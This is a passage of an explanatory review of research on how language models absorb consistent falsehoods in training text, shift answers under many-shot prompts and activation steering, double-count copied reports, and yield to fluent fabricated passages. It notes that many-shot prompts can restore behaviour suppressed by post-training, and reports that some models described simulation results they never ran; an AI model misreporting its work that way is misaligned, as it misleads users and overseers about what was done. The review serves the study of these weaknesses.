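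Coordinated errors also gain quickly as they become more common. When 60% of the solutions followed a false rule, a 3.5-million-parameter model ranked the false solution higher in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, the model did so in 90% of pairs. With four random errors for every correct solution, an 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one a share of 36%, compared with its 20% share of the training solutions.

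### What Krestnikov withdrew

The first version of the paper made stronger claims. Its main evidence was an effect of the pairwise measure, which Krestnikov had taken as a sign that models filter out errors when they can't predict which false rule applies. In the text used for this test, each problem's error followed one of several false rules, picked at random. The correct solution won 47% of pairwise comparisons with one rule and 79% with two, but its share of the probability was almost the same, at 47.9% and 47.8%. The second rule split the probability of a false answer between two answers, so each was easier to beat.

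Krestnikov also no longer claims compression as the mechanism, although the word is still in the title. The idea was that training favors whatever takes the least space to store. A model can store a correct rule or a consistent false rule once, but it has to store random errors one by one. If so, the model should favor the truth more as the false rule gets more complicated. Krestnikov tested this with a false rule that adds a number from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries to a product. In the 86-million-parameter model, the correct share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively, so it did not rise with the size of the table. Compression remains a possible interpretation, but these experiments did not measure it.

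The first of those figures is an exception to the main result. With a one-entry table, the rule always adds the same number, so it is a single consistent false rule, yet the correct solution scored above 50% at every model size. This may be because the rule changes only the first multiplication in a derivation and leaves the rest correct, which makes the false solution only partly consistent. Krestnikov has no measurements that explain the exception.

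### Errors that a model can predict

Another experiment used larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and tested them on problems they had not seen. Krestnikov kept the same list of about 17 or 18 possible wrong answers per problem, but changed how one was selected for the training text. In one condition, the selection depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern a model can learn. In another, it depended on the sum of all the visible numbers, and no model learned the pattern. For comparison, other models were trained on a single false rule, which gives only one wrong answer per problem.

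| How the training text chose its wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
| From the sum of all visible numbers | 53.2–56.1% |
| By a single false rule | 49.3–50.7% |
| From one last digit | 43.1–44.7% |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the models could not predict the error. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was between 47.6% and 49.2% in the two smallest of these models. Models of the same sizes trained without false answers scored above 96%, so the mathematics itself was not too hard for them.

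In the result for one last digit, the correct answer's share of the probability fell below half because the models also gave probability to the other wrong answers. The correct answer still had about 64 to 72% when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit picked out. The result therefore doesn't mean that the models adopted the false system, and Krestnikov can't tell whether they moved towards it or just became less sure of the true one. The training texts also contained different problems, and the largest models had only two training runs per condition.

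Krestnikov also tested ordinary prose, using 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. When a global substitution changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", models preferred the original paragraph in only 45.9 to 48.7% of pairs, again close to chance. Random substitutions gave about 70%, but that figure can't be interpreted, because a model with no preference would win nearly every such comparison. The global substitution is also a weak test of falsehood, because it changes "Paris is the capital of France" to "Tokyo is the capital of Japan", which is also true.

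### The argument that truths support one another

Unlike most real falsehoods, the false rules in these experiments conflicted with little else in the training text. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *AIs Want to Be Honest* that in a large collection of text, a falsehood conflicts with many other statements, even distantly related ones. A new claim in biology has to fit with physics, and every textbook, map and novel that mentions London supports the claim that it is the capital of England. "Truth itself is a coherent system," Kelly writes, and he argues that a model that learns how this system fits together will be biased towards truth.

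Two of Krestnikov's side experiments come closer to testing this. In one, the problems with a false rule also contained checks that tied them to other areas of mathematics. The 3.5-million-parameter model then preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%, and the 86-million-parameter model in 60.5%, up from 51.4%. In the other, making correct problems from other areas a quarter of the training text raised the preference for correct derivatives from 35% to 56%, but a larger share raised it less. Both results support Kelly's idea that connections matter, but Krestnikov measured them only by the pairwise method, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

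Kelly also says that the bias towards truth comes from consensus, which is a weaker basis than the fit among truths. A reader who replied to the essay listed highly coherent systems that turned out to be false, including geocentrism and racial pseudoscience. A model trained only on astronomy books from before Copernicus would encounter many mutually supporting claims for a stationary Earth. Kelly's other evidence is that Claude, Anthropic's model, describes correct answers as more satisfying and coherent. This is weak evidence, because people describe correct answers the same way and Claude learned from their writing.

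### How a representation of truth could arise

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) give a more precise version of the optimistic argument in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. They propose that authors who are right about one subject tend to be right about others and to share features such as a formal style. A model can then predict text better by inferring what kind of author wrote it. The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early chat model, on true answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. On unrelated questions of the same kind, its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%.

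They also trained small models on arithmetic by four simulated authors, who could use each operator correctly or incorrectly. When two authors were mostly right about every operator and the other two mostly wrong, a probe could predict from the model's internal activity whether the model would answer correctly, even for operators the probe had not been trained on. When each author was right about a different set of operators, the probe did worse.

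In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) show how such a representation can arise without any clues from style. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, which they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Their training sequences contain two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "the capital of France, Paris; Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random.

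The first pair therefore tells the model how far to rely on its stored answer for the second. When there are very many possible attributes, using this information lowers the loss by

H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is largest, at one bit per sequence, when half the sequences are true. When 99% are true, it is only about 0.08 bits, but the models still learned to use it. They memorized the attributes within about 1,000 training batches and began to separate true sequences from false ones after about 7,500.

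The simplest model compares the answer in the text with the one it has stored. Reading "the capital of France" adds a signal for the stored answer, Paris, and reading an answer subtracts a signal for that answer. The two signals largely cancel out if the text gives "Paris", but both remain if it gives "Rome". The model then scales the total to a fixed size, so when less is left over from the first pair, the signal for the stored answer to the second is stronger, and the model predicts that answer with more confidence. The same difference in size lets a simple probe tell the true sequences from the false ones.

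In this model, "true" means "the attribute that most often follows this subject". If the training text usually named Lyon as the capital of France, the mechanism would treat "Lyon" as true and "Paris" as false. The co-occurrence account therefore explains both how a model could represent truth and how a widespread, consistent falsehood could get into that representation.

The evidence that false statements cluster in real text is thin. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certain to have happened, certain not to have happened, or something in between. Two events from the same article were both labelled as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict. But an event gets that label even when the article accurately reports that it didn't happen, as in "the merger did not go ahead", so the figure at least partly measures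 how often denials appear together.

Tests on larger models give better support. In Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, two false sentences before a statement made its correct ending 4.55 times less probable than two true ones did. Ravfogel and colleagues then calculated the average difference between the model's internal activity on true and on false statements, and added it to the model's activity as it read. This tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences. The representation therefore affects the model's answers, as Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use requires. In Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, the ability to separate true contexts from false ones grew gradually during training. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that scaling produced this ability in Pythia, and they don't claim that their mechanism is the only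 one.

A model can also learn which sources to trust from how often they agree with other text. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of invented people, attributed to made-up newspapers. For some people, other biographies supported one newspaper's claims more often than its rival's. The model then favored that newspaper's claims about other people too, even though both newspapers had equal support there. In a separate test without named sources, it preferred newspaper-style facts to conflicting novel-style facts 64% of the time. Both preferences are sensible when agreement and formal style are signs of accuracy, but they would also make a model more likely to accept false council minutes written in the usual official style.

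### The claim that transformers track only coherence

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that a transformer has no access to truth. They are responding to the second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument, that false answers survive post-training because most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that better tests cannot solve the problem because a transformer is a "coherence engine" that learns which words occur together. In their view, it has to produce some continuation, so where its training text is thin, it fills the gap with words that fit the patterns it has learned, and it produces even "I don't know" as one of these patterns because it cannot recognize the gap.

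The training loss has no term for truth, and Krestnikov's models treated most consistent false rules much like the true ones. But it goes too far to say that a transformer cannot represent the difference between truth and falsehood. Ravfogel and colleagues found an internal difference between true and false statements that affects what the model predicts next. This difference arises from patterns in text, many of which exist because the writers had observed the world. The model's connection to the world is therefore indirect, and it fails when the writers share the same error.

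The claim about "I don't know" also looks too strong. OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions in a test of short factual answers and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. The two models answered almost the same share correctly, 22% and 24%. "I don't know" may well be a learned pattern of words, but the newer model seems to use it mostly where it would otherwise have been wrong. The comparison is loose, since the models differ in other ways.

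In their experiments, Ackermann and Emanuilov added an outside program that checks each claim against a structured database and makes the model abstain if the claim fails. They report that this prevented all false answers. The result shows that an outside check can work, but not that one is necessary, and the check's reliability depends on the quality of the database.

### What small models leave open

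Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, and the results may not extend to them. The 86-million-parameter models never got a multi-step arithmetic problem right when they wrote out the solution themselves. A model that can't do the calculation has no independent way to detect a false rule, but a more capable model might. Design matters as well as size. A 418-million-parameter model of a recent design gave the correct answer a share of 56.8% against random errors on unseen problems, compared with 51.2% for a 413-million-parameter model of an older design.

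Larger models did no better against a single false rule, and the correct share stayed near 50% up to 3.08 billion parameters. But they trained on the same narrow kind of text as the smaller models. A model trained on much of the internet has learned many more facts that could conflict with a false claim, and researchers have tested this by fine-tuning such models on invented documents.

Larger models do not steadily get better at telling truth from plausibility during pretraining. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of the open model OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters. They gave each model obviously true and obviously false claims with the correct labels, then asked about claims that sound wrong but are right, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance on these claims rose and fell during training,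 while scores on common tests stayed stable.

In a related test, the answers to a series of sums ran 1, 2, 3, and the model had to work out the next sum instead of continuing the sequence. The 32-billion model's accuracy swung from 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of training to 0% after 2.19 trillion, then back to 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues think that shallow patterns and more general ones compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text may determine which kind the model uses.

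## How repeated examples in a prompt shift a model's answers

After training ends, a prompt can still change a model's answers. Suppose a prompt contains ten quiz questions, each followed by a wrong answer, and ends with an eleventh question. A model that would answer the last question correctly without the examples may now answer it wrongly, because a wrong answer better fits the pattern of the first ten.

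### Working out what kind of text this is

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) trace in-context learning to the coherence of pretraining documents. A recipe stays a recipe to the end, so a model that works out early what kind of document it is reading can predict the rest better. They propose that a model treats a prompt the same way, inferring what the examples have in common and continuing accordingly. They trained models to predict a small set of artificial documents that follow hidden patterns, and these models also learned from examples in a prompt.

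In symbols, the proposal is

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | question, T) × p(T | examples)

where T is a kind of text and the sum runs over all the kinds the model has learned. The examples affect only the last factor, which is the probability that the prompt is a text of kind T.

The quiz might be part of an answer key or a list of common mistakes. Ten wrong answers are strong evidence that it is a list of mistakes, so a model that infers this and adds another mistake is reasoning well. It has no reason to think any of the mistakes are true. A teacher who found the page could also add another wrong answer without believing any of them.

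The same prompt can be strong evidence about the text it comes from and no evidence about the world. Suppose a prompt consists of ten notes from a folder, all written by one forger and all reporting that a footbridge is closed. The forger would have written them whether the bridge was open or closed, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a reader learns nothing about the bridge. But the notes are much more probable if the folder always calls the bridge closed than if its notes disagree, so they are strong evidence that the folder is consistent, whoever wrote them. Pretraining rewards a model for being right about the folder, and for being right about the bridge only where the state of the bridge helps to predict the text.

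When a model gives a false answer after ten false examples, its beliefs may have changed, or it may just be continuing the pattern in the prompt.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper on learning from evidence, cautions that Xie and colleagues' mathematical argument is about an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of simple random processes, so it does not prove that models perform Bayesian inference on any prompt in ordinary language. The paper also cautions that predictions consistent with Bayes' theorem do not show that a model has had any experience of what the text is about.

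### A scaling law for two framings

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a formula for how fast examples change a model's predictions. Suppose a text of kind T gives each example in the prompt probability P, and the examples are independent once the kind of text is known. The probability of n examples is then Pⁿ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the text is of kind T is proportional to Pⁿρ, where ρ is the probability of that kind before any examples (the prior). To predict the next example, the model averages P over the kinds of text, weighting each by its current probability.

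With only two kinds of text, or framings, this gives

p(next example) = (P₊ᴷⁿ⁺¹ρ₊ + P₋ᴷⁿ⁺¹ρ₋) / (P₊ᴷⁿρ₊ + P₋ᴷⁿρ₋)

P₊ is the probability of each example under the framing the examples come from, and P₋ is its probability under the rival framing. The priors of the two framings are ρ₊ and ρ₋, and n is the number of examples. K measures how much the model learns from each example. Arora and colleagues added it because some examples are longer or more informative than others. With K = 1, each example counts as one update.

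The odds of the examples' framing against its rival are (ρ₊/ρ₋) × (P₊/P₋)ᴷⁿ. This is the product formula for independent witnesses, with examples replacing the witnesses.

Suppose that a false framing predicts each false answer with probability 0.9, that ordinary text predicts it with probability 0.3, and that K = 1. Each example then multiplies the odds of the false framing by 3. If its prior probability is 1 in 1,000, the odds start at 1 to 999. After six examples they are 729 to 999, and the seventh makes the false framing more likely than ordinary text. If the prior is 1 in 1,000,000, this takes 13 examples.

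| Examples | Prior 1 in 1,000: false framing | Prior 1 in 1,000: next answer false | Prior 1 in 1,000,000: false framing | Prior 1 in 1,000,000: next answer false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% | 0.0001% | 30% |
| 5 | 20% | 42% | 0.02% | 30% |
| 7 | 69% | 71% | 0.2% | 30% |
| 10 | 98% | 89% | 6% | 33% |
| 13 | 99.9% | 90% | 61% | 67% |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 90% | 98% | 89% |

Making the false framing a thousand times less probable at the start therefore delays the shift by six examples but does not prevent it, because the prior multiplies the odds only once, while each example multiplies them by 3. On this formula, only a prior of exactly zero, or examples that are no more likely under the false framing than in ordinary text, would prevent the shift. A low prior can also look safer than it is. After ten examples, a model with the lower prior still answers almost as it did at the start,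 but six more examples shift its answers almost completely to the false framing.

Outlandish falsehoods can establish a false framing faster than plausible ones, as long as they follow a pattern that the framing predicts. An answer that would hardly ever appear in ordinary text is strong evidence that the text is not ordinary. Under the formula, if each false answer had a probability of 0.03 in ordinary text instead of 0.3, the false framing would need only three examples to overcome a prior of 1 in 1,000.

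Arora and colleagues used the formula to study what post-training changes. They pretrained small models on text from five random processes, then fine-tuned them on one of the five. Moderate fine-tuning sharply raised the prior of that process but left most of what the models had learned about the others intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before their priors moved. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts instead had a larger effect on what the models had learned, but it also made the preferred texts less probable.

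A comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. Instruction-tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, had lowered the prior probability of unwanted behaviour, but the probability of that behaviour still approached its maximum as the number of examples grew. Many-shot prompts, which contain many examples of the same kind, can therefore bring back behaviour that post-training suppressed.

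The evidence for the formula is mixed. When Arora and colleagues fitted it to the first 5% of the examples given to their small models, it predicted the rest with a normalized error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three formulas not based on Bayes' theorem. On seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all four formulas fitted about equally well. Arora and colleagues therefore say their results are compatible with a Bayesian account, but do not claim to have proved it.

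### Later examples count for less

In the scaling law, the hundredth example multiplies the odds by as much as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, let the weight of the examples decline:

log odds = b + γN¹⁻ᵅ

Here N is the number of examples, b is the logarithm of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is a discount between 0 and 1. With α = 0, every example counts in full, as in the scaling law. With α = 0.5, it takes four times as many examples to double the evidence. The probability that the model follows the examples is 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). This probability forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against N¹⁻ᵅ. The first examples hardly change the answers, a few more change them quickly, and then the curve levels off.

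In one test, the prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences from financial news with permuted labels, so that every positive sentence might be labelled "negative", for example. This rule is false but consistent, much like those in Krestnikov's training texts, but it appears only in the prompt. In other tests, the examples were yes-or-no answers that fit a persona, such as someone who believes that life has no meaning. The formula's predictions for data not used to fit it had a correlation with the model's behaviour of 0.96 for the permuted labels and 0.98 on average for five personas. The model needed many more examples to adopt the permuted labels than to adopt a persona.

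Llama 3.1 70B began to match the personas after only a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. One would expect this if larger models are better at identifying the kind of text in the prompt.

Bigelow and colleagues also changed the model's answers through activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity. Within a moderate range, this shifted the log odds by the same amount however many examples the prompt contained. In their formula, steering therefore acts like a change in the prior, and a small amount can change the model's answer when the examples have already brought it close to switching. However, they fitted the curve to averages over many random prompts, so we can't use it to predict when a model will switch on a particular prompt.

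The tipping point is the number of examples at which the odds are even. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, give it as

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With a prior of 1 in 1,000 and a ratio of 3, b is about −6.9 and γ about 1.1. Without a discount, N* is 6.3, so the false framing leads after seven examples, as in the table. With α = 0.5, N* is 39.5, so it leads after 40. Lowering the prior to 1 in 1,000,000 raises that to 159, an increase of 119 examples, compared with six without the discount. N¹⁻ᵅ still grows without limit, so enough examples will outweigh any prior above zero, although a model's maximum context length may keep a prompt from holding that many.

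The formula fits the model's behaviour, but more than one mechanism could produce that behaviour. Transformers contain attention heads, components that pass information between positions in a text, and some of these copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. A model could continue a pattern this way without inferring anything about the text as a whole.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B infers the structure behind a prompt or simply copies its patterns. They arranged 16 words in a grid or a ring, gave the model long sequences made by moving at random between neighboring words, and had it predict the next word. When half of the text came from each arrangement, the model's internal activity represented the grid and the ring separately, whereas they would expect simple copying to blend the two. The model also behaved as if the grid, which has more links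 and takes longer to describe, were less likely from the start. But other results suggested that copying mattered too, and they conclude that copying and inference probably work side by side.

### Examples that share an author

Kowalyshyn and colleagues say α reflects "diminishing returns from correlated observations". If that were right, the discount might give a model some protection against a forger who wrote every example in a prompt.

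Bigelow and colleagues derive their discount for repeated examples from a curve that describes how models behave. They start with a learner for whom evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples. Earlier studies had found that a model's error on the Nth example falls roughly as A/Nᵅ, where A is a constant. Summing this over all the examples gives AN¹⁻ᵅ/(1 − α), and they scale the evidence to match, so each new example adds less evidence than the last. Nothing in the derivation depends on who wrote the examples, so ten examples by ten authors would get the same discount as ten by one.

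The curve also doesn't have the shape it should have if the examples shared a source. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard result for reports with normally distributed errors. If the errors of any two reports have correlation c, then k reports count as k / (1 + (k − 1)c) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten reports count as 2.7, a hundred count as 3.3, and no number of reports counts as more than 3.34. With α = 0.5, by contrast, a hundred examples count as ten and ten thousand count as a hundred.

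A model should discount examples for sharing a source only when it uses them as evidence about the world. When it is only trying to predict the text, a hundred examples by one author are very good evidence of how that author's text continues.

To see whether models make the correction there, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked four models to judge claims about invented people, about whom the models could have no stored knowledge. The models saw news reports of each claim and answered "true" or "false". The table shows how often they accepted 80 false claims:

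| Model | One report | Three identical reports from different outlets | The same three, with a note that they are one wire story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Accepting a report about an unknown person is not unreasonable in itself, and the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. But two word-for-word reprints add no information to the original, and they greatly increased acceptance by the two smaller models. This was partly due to the outlet names. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Acceptance did not keep rising with the number of copies, which is inconsistent with an S-shaped curve. With ten copies from different outlets, Llama 3.2 accepted 44% of the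 claims and phi4 accepted 50%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model of 2025, only partly accounted for a note explaining that the three reports were rewrites of one story. With this note, it still accepted 36% of the claims when the reports used different wording.

More recent models can correct for dependence between reports almost exactly when they are told how strong it is. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly reports from the same source were correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three if they are independent, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one if they are copies. At correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol both weighted the reports to within 0.01 of the correct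 value.

Smaller models from the same companies did worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies as worth 2.9 independent reports, and GPT-6 Luna stayed too close to the prior. These two answered without first writing out intermediate steps, while the two larger models reasoned briefly, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of reasoning.

Telling a model to count each source once is a risky remedy. The instruction made Haiku more accurate when the reports were copies but less accurate when they were independent. Opus and Sol also became less accurate with independent reports, because they followed the instruction. The right correction depends on how the reports were produced. Shao and colleagues gave the models that information, but a forger would withhold it.

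### Whether models update as Bayes' theorem requires

Other researchers have compared how far examples shift a model's answers with the shift that Bayes' theorem requires, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

The most favorable early result, which concerns model size, comes from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025), which tested pretrained models with up to about 14 billion parameters on short texts. The researchers measured, for example, how probable a model found "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the end of "My favourite author is". They then inserted the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" and measured again. In separate runs, they measured how probable the model found that sentence after each author's name. These likelihoods show how far the model's odds between Austen and Shakespeare should have moved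 if it followed Bayes' theorem.

Over 6,460 such comparisons, the correlation between expected and actual movements was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Across models, the correlation increased closely in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But correlation doesn't measure whether the movements are the right size, so a model that always moved a third as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. In the families that Imran and colleagues report in detail, the models moved only about 30 to 48% as far as their own likelihoods required.

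*BayesBench*, by Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), found that models can adjust their predictions too little or too much in response to repeated examples. They showed seven open models a series of coin flips, one at a time, and asked each model to predict the next. If every bias was equally likely at the outset, the correct probability of heads after t flips is (1 + number of heads) / (2 + t), which gives 74.5% after 75 heads in 100 flips. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%. Larger models distinguished the coins better, but their predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 100%.

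Part of this overshooting may come from the question the model was asked. Samanta and colleagues treated the model's probability of answering "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. But someone who knows that a coin lands heads three times in four should answer "heads" every time they are asked to predict the next flip. A model that did the same would look overconfident even if it had estimated the bias correctly.

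*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) reports the most systematic negative result, with an important exception. It first checks whether models' stated probabilities obey the basic rules of probability. Someone who gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 60% and 50% breaks these rules and, if they bet accordingly, would pay 1.10 for two tickets that together return at most 1. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, more than half of the sets of answers were inconsistent for almost every model and rule tested. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent in 10% of cases and the open model Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30.

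Filbry and colleagues had models identify an unknown animal by asking yes-or-no questions, and an invented protein by choosing among invented experiments. Without reasoning, all five models departed far from Bayes' theorem, and by the end they gave the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. With reasoning, recent models calculated the protein probabilities almost exactly, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions about the animal.

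A harder version of the protein task had no exact formula, so the answer required a simulation. Models recognized this but could not run one, and some reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct probabilities.

Scientific evidence is harder to weigh, because nobody tells the model how strongly each result counts for or against a hypothesis. For *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) drew up 96,000 hypotheses from published biological data. A hypothesis might be that a particular drug lowers the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells. A model read up to 16 results from related experiments and, after each one, gave the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers could then check whether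 the hypotheses turned out to be right as often as the changes in probability implied.

Every model overreacted to new results. The researchers calculated the number by which a model's updates, measured in log odds, would have to be multiplied to be the right size on average. This factor was 0.13 for the open model Qwen3 without reasoning, which means its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned at length, also had factors below 1. Both were fairly good at ranking likely hypotheses above unlikely ones, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. They tended to underestimate the probability that a hypothesis was right, which is compatible with overreacting to each new result. After further training that rewarded accurate probabilities, a version of Qwen3 reached a factor of 0.89.

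### Why the verdicts differ

These studies use the same theorem but different standards for the correct update. Imran and colleagues, and Filbry and colleagues in the animal game, compare a model with its own likelihoods. The coin and protein tests use a known random process, and Igoe and colleagues use the outcomes of real experiments. The same update can be too small by one standard and too large by another. Suppose a model multiplies the odds by 3 after seeing a piece of evidence, when its own likelihoods imply it should multiply them by 9. It has moved half as far as it should on a logarithmic scale. But if actual outcomes show that such evidence should multiply the odds by only 1.5, the model has overreacted.

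Reasoning accounts for much of the remaining difference, but its benefit depends on the task. In the protein task, the prompt includes every probability needed, so a model that reasons can calculate the answer with Bayes' theorem. In the biology task, it first has to estimate how much a result in one cell line shows about another, and the frontier models got this wrong even with long reasoning. A model can also apply Bayes' theorem correctly and still get a wrong answer if its likelihoods are wrong. For example, if it treats copies of a report as independent reports, it can become nearly certain of a falsehood without making any arithmetic errors.

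A model may also fail to make full use of a correct judgment it has already made. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how probable models found various answers before and after an outside source, such as a calculator, proposed one. Bayes' theorem requires a model to count its earlier odds in full, but on arithmetic problems, the nine models measured in effect raised those odds to a power of only 0.20 to 0.65. At a power of 0.4, a model that had favored the right answer by 9 to 1 would act as if it had favored it by only 2.4 to 1, so a wrong answer from the calculator would need much less support to win. Each repetition of the evidence had less effect than the last, and the order of the evidence also mattered.

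Asking a model to check the proposed answer did not reliably help. On some logical problems, models that correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time when asked to solve the problem. In terms of the working definition of belief, what these models stated about a claim differed from what they acted on. Tests that ask a model only whether a statement is true would not detect this difference.

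## Fabricated passages and false premises

When a passage in a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, researchers call it a knowledge conflict. Early experiments suggested that models usually keep their stored answer, but most created the conflict by replacing one name in a true passage. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". Given this sentence and asked for the capital of the USA, ChatGPT still answered Washington, D.C. The country and the monument both fit Washington, so the sentence gave the false answer very little support.

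### Fluent passages

Xie and colleagues tested what happens when the whole passage supports the false answer. They first asked each of eight models a question without any documents and had it write its answer with some background. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. One passage described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentioned a government website, a royal palace and several museums. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, because the change suggested it had no firm answer.

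Each model then read some passages and chose between its original answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain". The table shows how often three of the models kept their original answer on questions about people, places and works, leaving out the "uncertain" replies:

| Passages supporting the original answer | Passages contradicting it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
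| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

When every passage contradicted a model's answer, the model almost always abandoned it. Before any filtering, GPT-4 got 49% of these questions wrong, and in such cases the contradicting passage gave the right answer. The low percentages in the first row therefore include both cases where a model accepted a falsehood and cases where it accepted a correction, so they don't measure how often the models were deceived.

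Xie and colleagues also concluded that models have a strong confirmation bias, because the models often kept their original answer once a passage supported it. The results with one passage on each side are weak evidence of this. Two equally good passages cancel out, so a model should return to its original answer even without a confirmation bias, and ChatGPT chose the other answer more often than its own. A test with very short passages is more convincing. When the researchers cut the contradicting passage down to its bare answer, ChatGPT's acceptance of it fell from 57% to 19%, but cutting the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference.

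Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, compared one-sentence substitutions with coherent paragraphs. In tests on national capitals with Gemma 2B, a small open model, the true answer had a probability of only 3% after a coherent false paragraph. They also switched off parts of the model one at a time. Without one attention head, the false answer became 13 percentage points more probable after a one-sentence substitution but 17 points less probable after a coherent paragraph. These opposite effects are a good reason not to apply results from one-word swaps to fluent passages, even within a single model.

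### Models that keep their stored answer

Fluent passages do not always win. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, built a collection called Fakepedia, in which a language model wrote paragraphs around false facts, such as an Eiffel Tower in Rome. Other models then read a paragraph and chose between the true answer and the one in the paragraph. The table shows how often they chose the false answer:

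| Model | Told to use only the paragraph | Without that instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 90% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22% | 1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 90% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November version) | 50% | 27% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 1% |

GPT-4 Turbo rarely gave the paragraph's false answer without being told to rely on the paragraph, and it usually gave the true answer even when the prompt told it to use nothing else. It was easier to mislead when the paragraph implied the false fact only through another false fact. In that case, when told to use only the paragraph, it chose the false answer half the time, although Monea and colleagues note that it may have been guessing.

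Llama 2 7B was tested in both studies. It followed a pair of contradicting passages about 97% of the time in the earlier one, but followed a Fakepedia paragraph only 1% of the time without an instruction. The choice of facts probably explains part of this difference. Monea and colleagues used facts that GPT2-XL, a much weaker model, could already complete correctly, while many of the questions in the earlier study were about obscure subjects. Xie and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was more likely to keep its answer on popular subjects. With a passage on each side, it kept its answer about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects. But familiarity can't explain why Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, which are about the same size, differed so much on the same facts. Their training must have led them to respond differently, but neither study shows which part of training caused this.

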